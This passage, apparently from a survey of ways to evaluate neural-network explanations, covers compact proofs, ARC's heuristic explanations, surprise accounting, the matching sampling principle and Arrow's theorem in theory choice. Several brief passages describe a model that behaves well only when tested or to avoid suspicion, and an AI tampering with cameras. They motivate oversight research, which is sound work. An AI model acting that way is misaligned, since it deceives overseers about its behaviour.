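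The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' experiment, is instead working on arguments that estimate a network's typical behaviour without ruling out the worst case. The choice between proof and such estimates depends partly on whether there is usually a short reason why noise stays small, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there isn't. If they are right, proof is too strict a standard for large networks, because even a complete account of a network's structure could yield a bound of 0.

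### Proofs since 2025

Recent work has proved more limited claims about larger networks. Checking that a network has some property for every input in a region is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. But the programs that do this checking, called verifiers, have improved rapidly, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026). *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses them to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. Its method can also guarantee agreement while the activations outside the circuit vary over a continuous range, whereas the usual tests try only particular replacement values.

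Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verifiers to sparse autoencoders for language models. In one of their examples, a synonym changed the most active features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. They therefore want a guarantee for a whole region of activations that includes those produced by synonyms. If H is this region, they look for the smallest δ they can prove such that

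|*h*ᵢ − ĥᵢ| ≤ δ for every activation *h* in H and every coordinate *i*

where ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of *h*. In layer 1 of GPT-2, they could typically prove a δ below 1, about as much as the model's own activations changed when they altered the wording. In later layers the limits were much looser. This was not just a weakness of the verifier, since direct searches for bad cases also found larger errors there.

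Training an autoencoder with this guarantee in mind reduced the proved limit by about 90 per cent in layer 6. Even so, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 most active features that they would stay in the top 20. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the instability of the language model, which changed its next-token prediction for 21 per cent of the smallest rewordings. A faithful explanation of such a model should change when its predictions change.

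These proofs cover one layer at a time. Verifiers cannot yet follow a region of inputs through the whole model, so Ladner and Althoff construct a separate region for each layer. They prove that the autoencoder approximates the activations, but not that its features explain the model's accuracy.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), from a project that Gross advised, aims at a proof about the whole model. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct the activations of many layers at once. The paper gives a general recipe for turning any crosscoder into a proof, so that researchers would no longer have to write one by hand for each network. It limits the error in layer *l* by

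εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + τₗ

where Kₗ is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference between two activations, and τₗ is a limit on the new error that arises in that layer. If ten layers could each double an error, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10 even if no layer added anything new.

The recipe saves work by treating features separately, so it gives poor results when they interact. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature at a neuron made up only about 30 per cent of the total contribution. A penalty on the other features raised this to 80 per cent but increased reconstruction error by 20 per cent. The standard again serves as a training target, and it favours explanations in which each neuron responds to one feature, whether or not the network works that way.

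The researchers tested the recipe mainly on a 33-million-weight language model that writes children's stories. They obtained useful bounds within a single MLP layer, but the errors were too large to prove anything useful about the whole model.

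## Scoring explanations by how well they predict, without proof

Proofs give weak guarantees for large networks because they must allow for small errors combining in the worst possible way. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes replacing the guarantee with a best estimate. ARC defines a "heuristic explanation" as a formal argument that gives a best estimate based on the structure identified so far, assumes there is no other structure, and can be revised when someone identifies more.

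For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are 0. But nobody has found a pattern in the digits either, so we can treat them as random and estimate a tenth. If someone found a pattern, we would have to revise the estimate.

Similarly, a heuristic explanation would treat the signs of the 10,000 small errors in the previous section as random and expect the errors mostly to cancel. ARC also published a heuristic explanation of the kind of network that Gross and colleagues trained to find the largest number. It roughly follows their cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proof's bounds.

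Interpretability researchers already reason this way informally. In one image network, a neuron that responds to curves feeds into a similar neuron in a later layer, and the weights between them suggest that the second neuron builds on the first. Researchers assume without proof that no third neuron cancels this effect, and they drop that assumption if somebody finds one.

### Whether every surprise has a reason

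This default is safe only if a badly wrong estimate is a sign of structure that someone could find. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this assumption the no-coincidence principle. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one ARC researcher's own view of the group's work, explains it as the idea that any behaviour a heuristic argument makes very unlikely must have a structural reason. For example, if we treat the prime numbers as random, we should expect infinitely many pairs that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If there were only finitely many, the principle implies that there would be a reason.

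ARC also believes that, in the right formal language, the reason need not be much longer than a statement of the surprising fact. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts this, and the Alignment Research Center's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his criticisms to readers. The possible counterexample he finds most worrying is the Hadamard conjecture, according to which, for every multiple of 4, there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, whose rows are all perpendicular to each other. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect the conjecture to be true, but he and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to hold that it is false or has a simple explanation nobody has found. No single case like this can refute the principle, because someone might still find an explanation.

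### Counting surprise in bits

ARC scores heuristic explanations by a method called surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An event with probability P has a surprise of log₂(1/P) bits, so a correct guess about a coin toss counts as 1 bit. The first term adds up the surprise of the coincidences in the explanation itself, where something fits for no stated reason. The second term measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still is if we accept the explanation. The two terms correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but both terms are in bits, so we can add them. Compact proofs don't specify how to weigh computation against accuracy.

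ARC illustrates the method with a circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. The upper and lower halves of the circuit each take the same eight inputs and combine them in pairs through seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. A final OR gate joins the two halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
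|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The final OR and the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The pattern of all the gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so noticing that the final gate is an OR reduces the surprise to 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits. Stating the explanation takes 1 bit because the gate could have been an AND.

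The NOT gates also follow a pattern. There are 15 pairs of corresponding wires in the two halves. In the eight pairs next to the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT gate. In the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Each pair had a one in two chance of fitting the pattern, so the pattern takes 15 bits to specify. It makes corresponding signals in the two halves tend to be opposites. The correlation between them is −1 at the first gates. If the AND and OR gates are random, it halves at each layer, so it is −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the probability of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125, or 0.78125.

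That saves only 0.08 bits, but the last step builds on it. Wherever the upper half has an AND gate, the lower half has an OR gate, and vice versa. These seven matches take 7 bits to describe. By De Morgan's laws, the lower half now always gives the opposite of the upper half, so one of them is always TRUE and nothing surprising remains.

Description length would treat this circuit differently. The shortest description of its outputs is "always TRUE", which contains no information about the gates. In an online discussion of the example, an ARC researcher explained that the aim of surprise accounting is to explain why this particular circuit behaves as it does, not to find a simpler model that could replace it.

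The score can also indicate when to stop looking for a better explanation. ARC built the circuit by choosing the upper half at random, then copying and negating it to make the lower half. This fixed 21 choices in the lower half, worth 21 bits, and the matching wires into the final gate and the choice of OR add 2 more. The explanation's 23 bits therefore equal the amount of selection that went into the circuit, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. If a network has only memorised unrelated facts, a lookup table could be the best explanation available.

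### How the alternatives affect the score

Noticing that the final gate is an OR takes 1 bit only because ARC considers circuits in which that gate could have been either an OR or an AND. If every gate could have been any of the 16 possible functions of two TRUE-or-FALSE inputs, noticing the OR would take 4 bits, and so would noticing each of the seven matches between the upper and lower gates.

| What the explanation points out | Total if gates are AND or OR | Total if gates can be any of 16 functions |
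|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 107.25 | 110.25 |
| The final OR and the pattern of NOT gates | 107.17 | 125.25 |
| The pattern of all the gates | 23 | 47 |

In the last column, the pattern of NOT gates makes the explanation 15 bits worse. A gate chosen from all 16 functions is as likely to reverse a signal as to preserve it, so the pattern alone no longer helps predict the final output. The full pattern is by far the best explanation in both columns, but the middle two swap places.

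When a reader asked about the surprise counted for the OR gate, the ARC researcher agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary to consider only AND and OR. He called the set of alternatives a "reference class" and said that the arbitrary choice of one was an obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting. ARC wants to allow explanations that use other reference classes, or several at once, but he said that the core issue remained unresolved. Choosing a reference class is much the same problem as choosing a language in which to measure description length.

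Using the first column makes sense for this circuit because the column reflects how ARC chose the gates. For a trained network, the reference class would have to come from how training produced its weights, which is much harder to describe.

### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes. Suppose we want to know how often a model produces a catastrophic output. We can run it on random inputs and count, but this takes a very long time if such outputs are rare.

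An explanation might let us estimate the probability of a rare event with far fewer runs than sampling would take. In ARC's example, a detector flags an output only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If an explanation assumes that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities and estimate that the detector flags one input in 10¹⁸. Measuring the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, while sampling the combined event would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions always occur together, the true rate is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. A proof would have to establish independence first, whereas a heuristic explanation can assume it by default.

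The matching sampling principle sets a standard for such estimates. Let M be an architecture, meaning a type of network whose weights θ have yet to be chosen. The first version of the principle states that every architecture has an estimator G, a procedure for estimating the network's average output. For any weights, there is an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, that allows G to meet three conditions for every error tolerance ε:

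- Time: G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- Accuracy: G's squared error is no larger than the error one would expect from 1/ε² random samples, that is, (G(θ, π, ε) − average over x of M(θ, x))² ≤ ε² × variance over x of M(θ, x).
- Method: G is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the estimate from the network's structure and does not infer it from sampled runs.

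For instance, if a network answers yes to about half its inputs, the variance of its answers is about 0.25. With ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs, and its estimate is typically off by about 0.005. G has to match that accuracy in a comparable time.

ARC's idea of an explanation is very different from that of most interpretability researchers. ARC expects π to be written in a formal language for an algorithm to read, and perhaps to be as long as the weights and as impossible for a person to read. A copy of the weights would still be worthless as an explanation, because G is already given them.

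ARC asks only that G match sampling because some facts about a network have no deeper reason. Suppose a network has 100 yes-or-no inputs but only the first ten affect its output, and it happens to output yes for 49 per cent of their 1,024 possible combinations. The explanation should state that only ten inputs matter, and G can then run the network on all 1,024 combinations. If G has time for only 512, it can run that many and count the rest as evenly split. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples. ARC expects a larger advantage in networks with more structure.

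### Questions the explanation cannot prepare for

ARC points out a flaw in this first version. G only has to estimate the network's average output, so π can just be that number, and G can copy it. The estimate would be perfect even though π explains nothing.

To prevent this, ARC divides the input into a context *c* and a remainder x, and asks for the average output in a randomly chosen context. The accuracy condition becomes:

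average over *c* of (G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − average over x of M(θ, *c*, x))² ≤ ε² × average over *c* of [variance over x of M(θ, *c*, x)]

For a lender's model that uses 100 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, *c* might fix 50 of them. The question would then be how often the model refuses applicants who share those 50 facts. There are about 10¹⁵ such questions. An explanation of ordinary length could list the answers to a few thousand, but not to that many.

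ARC requires G to be accurate only on average across contexts, because a context could itself contain a difficult program, and an explanation written beforehand cannot cover every possible program. But someone must then choose which distribution of contexts to use. An explanation could do well on typical applicants and badly on a small group that matters to a regulator, who would prefer a different explanation.

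The principle is also only a claim that a suitable explanation exists, which is of little use if nobody can find it. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had earlier identified finding explanations as a natural candidate for the main technical risk in ARC's plans, because there was no simple reason to think it feasible. ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle therefore adds a time limit. A training algorithm T turns a random seed *s* into weights, and an explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation. E may take at most a fixed multiple of T's time, and the error is averaged over seeds as well as contexts. If E took exactly as long as T, training and explaining a network would take twice as much computation time as training alone, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

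ARC wants E to follow the training because the finished weights may not be enough to explain the network. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network like this, analysing its weights would be hopeless, but an explainer that had tracked the structure as it formed might still describe it. The standard may therefore be impossible to apply to a network that a company has released without a record of its training.

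G does not have to check that π is true. Suppose training tries many random settings and keeps one whose average output happens to be unusually high. E can observe and record this, but there may be no short way to confirm it from the weights. ARC accepts that G must then rely on E. The evidence for the explanation is that the estimates are accurate across many training runs, rather than anything one could verify in the explanation itself. E and G could even share a private code, as verbalisers and reconstructors did. The estimates would be no less accurate, since nobody needs to read the explanation. But because the same π might be useless to another estimator, the score measures the explanation and the estimator together.

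If one estimator worked for every architecture, nobody could gain an advantage by choosing a convenient estimator. ARC shows that an estimator for a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, would be enough, but nobody has built such an estimator.

### What counts as mechanistic

Without the third condition, the principle would be trivial, because G could ignore the explanation and run the network on random inputs. Whether the principle is trivial therefore depends on what "mechanistic" means. ARC has not defined the word, but says its opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough for the principle to guide its research.

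Suppose, for example, that the known structure of a network with 20 yes-or-no inputs suggests that its average output is 0. G then runs the network on 100 inputs, and the output is 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because nothing in the known structure implies that the other million or so inputs resemble those 100. ARC believes that if the output really is always 1, a short explanation of this exists, but G should not return 1 until it has that explanation.

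Ignoring 100 results out of 100 would be perverse in most situations. ARC's reason for ignoring them is that a model could behave well whenever anyone tests it and badly elsewhere, and an estimate based on the tests would then be wrong in the case that matters most.

ARC has offered two rough rules. *Competing with sampling* suggests checking whether a method avoids random sampling, though it warns that this is not entirely correct. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* rules out assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, whether in the whole model, in one neuron or in anything built from the model. The rules conflict on a method that estimates how many numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors by checking some randomly chosen numbers and assuming an even split among the others. The method fails the first rule because it chooses numbers at random, but it passes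 the second because it doesn't use the results for those numbers to estimate the rest.

A research group can work with a concept like this if its members usually agree. It is less satisfactory as a standard for comparing rival explainers, because the condition that keeps it from being empty depends on one group's judgement.

### Results on random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) report ARC's clearest success so far in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They study plain networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and applies a simple non-linear function. The weights are random, and the network's inputs are drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network, given its weights.

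In the first layer, we can easily calculate each unit's average output without running the network. Each unit receives a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs, which is itself Gaussian, with mean 0 and a standard deviation σ that depends on the weights. If the unit outputs the sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise, its average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ.

Later layers receive sums that are only approximately Gaussian. Wu and colleagues therefore use cumulant propagation, which describes the activations in each layer by a set of numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a Gaussian shape. The method has three steps:

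1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs.
2. Calculate each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to a maximum order K.
3. Return the first-order cumulants of the output.

A higher K generally gives a more accurate estimate for wide networks but takes more computation. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, a version of the method can reach a given small error ε in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of units in each layer, while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers networks with polynomial non-linear functions, but the experiments mostly used the function described above.

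With 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4, although the theory implies they would overtake it again in wider networks. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in practice minor operations took up most of the running time. Wu and colleagues think better programming could fix this.

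The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. In one test, it used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that many runs is worse than guessing a probability of 0 for events rarer than 1 in 5,695. The method's relative error stayed below 30 per cent for events 100 times rarer than that threshold, and it beat every alternative tested until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than the threshold.

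Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network with eight units per layer to imitate a random one with 16. This worked, but ordinary training on samples was slightly more efficient. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as training makes the weights less random.

ARC also reports methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems. One is estimating the probability that a random point lies on the right side of many random boundaries at once. Others involve random logical formulas and the permanent of a random matrix, a quantity similar to the determinant. ARC has since launched a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve the estimates for random networks.

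These results are good evidence that one can sometimes estimate a network's behaviour without sampling it. They are much weaker evidence about explanations, because the weights were random, with no learned structure to explain, and π was empty in every successful case.

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained case was a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the second layer of weights. Here π contains tables of coefficients that describe the function the network computes. ARC found that enough of these tables would fit in π if the hidden layer was wide enough, but in 2025 it had only partly worked out how to calculate an estimate from them efficiently. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC still does not fully understand any non-trivial problem with learned structure, and that continued failure would be a "huge red flag".

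Wu and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure, provided it has the record of how training selected the weights. If so, one could, for example, estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play, though nobody has come close to doing this.

### Facts that have no explanation in the model

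Matolcsi's main objection concerns networks trained on data from the world. Given the word "Barack", the language model GPT-2 continues with "Obama". The full reason involves an American election and the history behind it, none of which is in the network. An explanation of GPT-2 has to take this pattern in the training data as given.

But one could try to excuse almost anything this way. If an explanation may accept as another brute fact that a model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it would miss a model that behaves well only to avoid suspicion. Matolcsi saw no principled way to allow the first kind of brute fact but exclude this one.

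Matolcsi also worried that an automatic explainer might look for connections that the model itself hasn't learned. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning any theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. An explainer rewarded for such connections could get stuck rediscovering physics that the model never learned, and never get to the parts that matter for safety. Matolcsi thought that a suitable score would have to reward explaining only what the model has learned, but he doubted that this makes sense.

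If a model solves problems by running code or searching the internet, a complete explanation of its success has to include facts about those tools, which are outside the model. It may also have to refer to people's goals. We can explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that competent employees want to keep them stocked, without knowing how they do it. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show that the diamond is safe" would be equally true of an AI that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the cameras.

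ARC first responded to these objections in 2025. One of its researchers agreed that no realistic application to AI safety could avoid the problem of brute facts, although he thought it would be easier to solve after ARC had a working theory of explanations.

A longer reply, almost certainly by Paul Christiano, appeared in the comments on Matolcsi's post in 2026. The writer mentions being "back at ARC", and Christiano returned there that year as executive director, a position he gives in *Paul Christiano*, his profile for the research training programme MATS.

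Christiano no longer thinks that some facts within a computation have no explanation. ARC used to think it might have to accept "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact about chess. It now expects a good explanation to predict how much less likely a model is to win without its queen, and to do so more accurately than playing out games would. Only facts about data from an unknown source, such as human writing, would remain unexplained.

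He also thinks ARC no longer has to decide which behaviours deserve an explanation. A network with a trillion weights would get a single explanation of about a trillion numbers, covering all the structure it had learned. The estimator would handle the unstructured details, and could work out more of them with more time. Answering a very specific question might require extra information, but no more than it takes to state the question.

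This answers Matolcsi's question about where to spend effort, at least for a self-contained system such as a chess program. But it requires a much more ambitious explanation, one that covers everything the network has learned. Christiano acknowledges that the difficulty has moved to the earlier stages of ARC's plan. Those stages depend on the matching sampling principle holding for trained networks, and there is so far very little evidence that it does.

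Christiano proposes learning brute facts about the world from data and preferring the simplest ones sufficient to derive the model's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is simple enough to qualify, but "This model always behaves well" would not qualify, because a precise statement of it would be about as complicated as the model. This is a reasonable way to separate the two cases, but it relies on a measure of simplicity, and Christiano accepts that ARC would still have to decide which facts about the data to include. He expects ARC could test the idea quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

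## Why a list of virtues does not yield one ranking

Description length, proof and prediction each measure only one or two of an explanation's merits. Philosophers of science have proposed longer lists, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine four of these lists in their Explanatory Virtues Framework. They call a property a virtue if explanations that have it are more likely to be true, other things being equal. They define each virtue without referring to the algorithm that produced the explanation, so the list could serve as a neutral standard if it gave a single overall ranking.

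### The four sources of the framework

The Bayesian virtues come from probability theory. An explanation E is accurate if it gives a high probability to the observed data x:

accuracy = P(x | E)

The logarithm of accuracy is the sum of two further virtues. Descriptiveness measures how well E predicts each observation xᵢ by itself, and co-explanation measures what E adds by connecting the observations:

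descriptiveness = sum over *i* of log P(xᵢ | E)

co-explanation = log P(x | E) − descriptiveness

Suppose a network answers yes to two questions. One explanation treats the answers as separate coin tosses. Another treats both answers as depending on a single hidden fact that the network computes, but doesn't specify the fact. Both explanations give each answer a probability of 1/2, so both have a descriptiveness of −2 bits. But the coin-toss explanation gives the pair of answers a probability of 1/4, so its co-explanation is 0 bits. The hidden-fact explanation gives the pair a probability of 1/2, so its co-explanation is 1 bit.

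Unification is the average co-explanation over the data expected if E were true, so one can calculate it before seeing any data. Precision is the average of log P(x | E) over the same expected data, and it is high for explanations that make narrow predictions.

Under these formulas, an explanation that predicts every observation with certainty has a co-explanation of 0, because all the probabilities are 1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give electromagnetism, which connects electricity with magnetism, as an example of a co-explanatory theory. But a version of it that predicted each observation perfectly would score no better on co-explanation than a list of the observations.

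In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn names five characteristics of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate scope with unification, and define fruitfulness as the probability that an explanation assigns to data its author did not have. They offer three measures of simplicity. Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation, conciseness is its description length, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

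The Deutschian virtues are falsifiability, which comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, and the physicist David Deutsch's requirement that an explanation be hard to vary. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is away with Hades. This predicts that winter comes everywhere at once, which is false, so the myth is falsifiable. But one could swap the characters for others and keep the same prediction. In the modern explanation, based on the tilt of the Earth's axis, changing a detail changes the prediction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

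hv(E) = log accuracy(E) − k(E)

where k is a measure of complexity. At a local maximum, no small edit to the explanation gives a higher value.

If k is in bits, this is the two-part description length with a minus sign. In the earlier example, a 40-bit rule left exceptions that took 110 bits to state, so its value is −150. Adding a 12-bit clause that covers one exception saves only 10 bits, which lowers the value to −152. But if a 15-bit clause could cover four exceptions, it would save 40 bits and raise the value to −125, so the original rule would not be hard to vary.

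Two rival explanations can both be at a local maximum. The two algorithms for XOR are an example if every small edit to either one makes it longer or makes it give wrong answers. We could then compare their values of hv, but since both algorithms are perfectly accurate, we would only be comparing their lengths.

The fourth source is Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim's account of explanation, in which a good explanation appeals to a general law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this virtue nomologicity and give no formula for it.

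### How the framework rates existing methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge whether each method accounts for a virtue well, moderately or poorly. For example, a method does well on fruitfulness if it tests explanations on new cases chosen to be difficult, moderately if the new cases resemble the old ones, and poorly if it uses no new cases. The table shows their grades for four methods. Clustering, the simplest, sorts inputs or activations into groups and uses the network's behaviour on a typical member to predict its behaviour on the rest.

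| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Falsifiable; the number of clusters controls simplicity | Often inaccurate for complex networks; gives no causal mechanism; may predict new cases badly |
| Sparse autoencoders | Accuracy, simplicity, falsifiability and prediction of new data; some co-explanation | Explanations may be easy to vary |
| Circuit analysis | Accuracy, including after interventions; falsifiability | Little unification or co-explanation; few general laws |
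| Compact proofs | Accuracy, simplicity, precision and causal mechanism | No known way to get informative bounds for much larger networks |

Sparse autoencoders partly satisfy co-explanation because one dictionary of features has to account for every activation. But some active features have little effect on the network's output, so one could change them freely. Researchers also often add features without a clear justification. Circuit researchers usually study one task at a time and gain nothing if two circuits share components.

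Even within circuit analysis, two of the usual criteria, completeness and small size, can conflict. A circuit is complete if removing any of its components has a similar effect on the circuit and on the whole network. Suppose a network has a backup component that takes over when the main one fails. A circuit with only the main component gives the right answers, but it is incomplete, because removing that component stops the circuit from working but not the network. Adding the backup makes the circuit complete but larger.

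Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that compact proofs are promising because they take many virtues into account. The comparison is a little uneven, because the other three methods produce explanations as well as evaluating them, whereas compact proofs only evaluate them. Compact proofs are also built to measure accuracy and simplicity, so they will do well on a list that includes both.

The framework also gives reasons to reject a record of the network's arithmetic as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate such a record highly on accuracy and precision, but not on simplicity, unification or fruitfulness. They also consider it easy to vary, since a small change to one weight seldom affects performance. Their fruitfulness rating makes sense for a record of past runs, but a full copy of the weights would predict every new output and so get a perfect score under the formula for fruitfulness.

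Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations. They do not assign relative weights to these three, and they allow researchers with different purposes to weigh the virtues differently.

### Kuhn on shared values and different choices

No single virtue is enough to make an explanation good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of conspiracy theories, which do very well on co-explanation because one hidden plot connects many events, but need many extra assumptions to explain away contrary evidence. Researchers therefore have to balance virtues against each other.

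Kuhn thought that scientists largely agree on what makes a theory good but can still reasonably disagree about which theory is best. One reason is that each criterion is imprecise. Simplicity, for example, can mean using fewer circles to explain the general pattern of the planets' movements, or needing less work to predict where a planet will be on a given night. Copernicus's Sun-centred system was simpler in the first sense, because it needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy's Earth-centred system needed two. But prediction took about as much work in either system, and this mattered more to most working astronomers.

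The criteria can also conflict. The accepted physics of Copernicus's time explained why stones fall and how water pumps work, but it was inconsistent with a moving Earth, so consistency favoured Ptolemy's system over Copernicus's. Accuracy did not decide between them, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Even accuracy alone can favour different theories, depending on which facts are being explained. The oxygen theory of combustion accounted for the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other more than their ores do.

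Kuhn concluded that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing between theories. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that Kuhn meant there are many acceptable algorithms, each with its own weights, and no neutral way to choose one. Okasha also argues that the imprecision of criteria such as simplicity is part of the weighting problem. We can replace "simplicity" with two precise criteria, such as the number of circles and the amount of calculation, but we then have to decide how much each one counts. We would also have to decide how to weight the framework's three measures of simplicity.

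### When majority comparison goes in a circle

One might hope to avoid weights altogether by preferring whichever of two explanations is better on more virtues. Suppose three explanations rank as follows:

| Virtue | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Simplicity | B | C | A |
| Scope | C | A | B |

If explanation A beats B on accuracy and scope, B beats C on accuracy and simplicity, and C beats A on simplicity and scope, then each explanation loses to another on two of the three virtues, so none is best. If researchers compare two of them and then compare the winner with the third, whichever explanation they leave until last will win.

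Giving explanations points for their position on each virtue avoids circular rankings, but the order of two explanations can then depend on a third. Suppose first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. If the order is A, B, C by accuracy and B, C, A by simplicity, B gets 3 points and A gets 2. Now replace C with another explanation, D, so that the order is A, D, B by accuracy and B, A, D by simplicity. A now gets 3 points and B gets 2.

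Okasha argues that every rule of this kind has some such fault. He relies on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 about combining voters' rankings of candidates into one overall ranking. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter and each theory as a candidate. The rule then has to meet four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: it gives an overall ranking, without circles, however the theories rank on each criterion.
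- Weak Pareto: if one theory is better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion always decides which of two theories ranks higher.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two theories depends only on how those two compare on each criterion.

Arrow's theorem implies that no rule can meet all four conditions when there are three or more theories. Majority comparison fails the first, and counting points fails the last. Kuhn's problem was that too many rules are acceptable, but this result suggests that none is.

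The theorem applies only to choices among three or more theories. Majority comparison works for two, and Kuhn's own examples mostly involve two. But scientists often have more to choose from. For instance, if two quantities rise together, either could cause the other, or something else could cause both. The dispute over networks trained on group operations also began with two explanations and soon had three.

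Another way to get a single ranking is to rank by accuracy and use the other criteria only to break ties. Okasha objects that scientific data contain errors, so a theory that fits the data perfectly will fit the errors too. A network's recorded outputs contain no such measurement errors, but the rule would still work badly there, because it would always rank an explanation with a single mistake below the bare weights.

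### Measuring how much better one theory is

Okasha finds a more promising way out in the work of the economist Amartya Sen. Arrow's rule uses only rankings, which do not show whether one theory is slightly or far simpler than another. Sen showed that social choices can meet Arrow's other requirements if we replace rankings with numbers that we can compare between people. Without such comparisons, the extra detail in the numbers is generally not enough.

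Bayesian statistics ranks theories by multiplying each theory's prior probability, meaning its probability before the evidence, by the probability it gives to the evidence. Suppose one theory has a prior of 0.6 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.1, while another has a prior of 0.3 and gives the evidence a probability of 0.3. The products are 0.06 and 0.09, so the second theory ranks higher. If the first theory gave the evidence a probability of 0.2, its product would be 0.12 and it would rank higher, although the order of the theories on each criterion would be the same. A rule that used only those orders would have to rank the theories the same way in both cases.

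Okasha's other example is the Akaike criterion, which scores a statistical model by the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the data, minus its number of adjustable parameters. A parabola has three parameters and a straight line has two, so the parabola scores higher only if it improves the log-probability by more than 1.

In a reply to Okasha's paper that shares its main title, *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Stegenga doubts that scientists can often compare virtues in this way. Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, agrees that they can do so only in some cases, but notes that the virtues need not share a scale. If each virtue has a meaningful zero and no negative values, scientists need only compare a percentage gain in one with a percentage loss in another.

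*Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* and Boyer Kassem's *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (2026) propose grades instead of exact numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's three grades could be used the same way. Replacing C with D would not change A's or B's grades, so it could no longer reverse their order. But someone would have to decide whether a high grade for simplicity is worth as much as a high grade for fruitfulness.

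A rule that subtracted twice the number of parameters would also avoid Arrow's problem, as Akaike's rule does, but it would sometimes choose a simpler model. Okasha therefore accepts that richer measurements may lead back to Kuhn's problem of too many acceptable rules. Bayesians and defenders of the Akaike criterion have arguments for their own rules, and Okasha leaves open whether those arguments succeed.

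### Which combinations of rankings can occur

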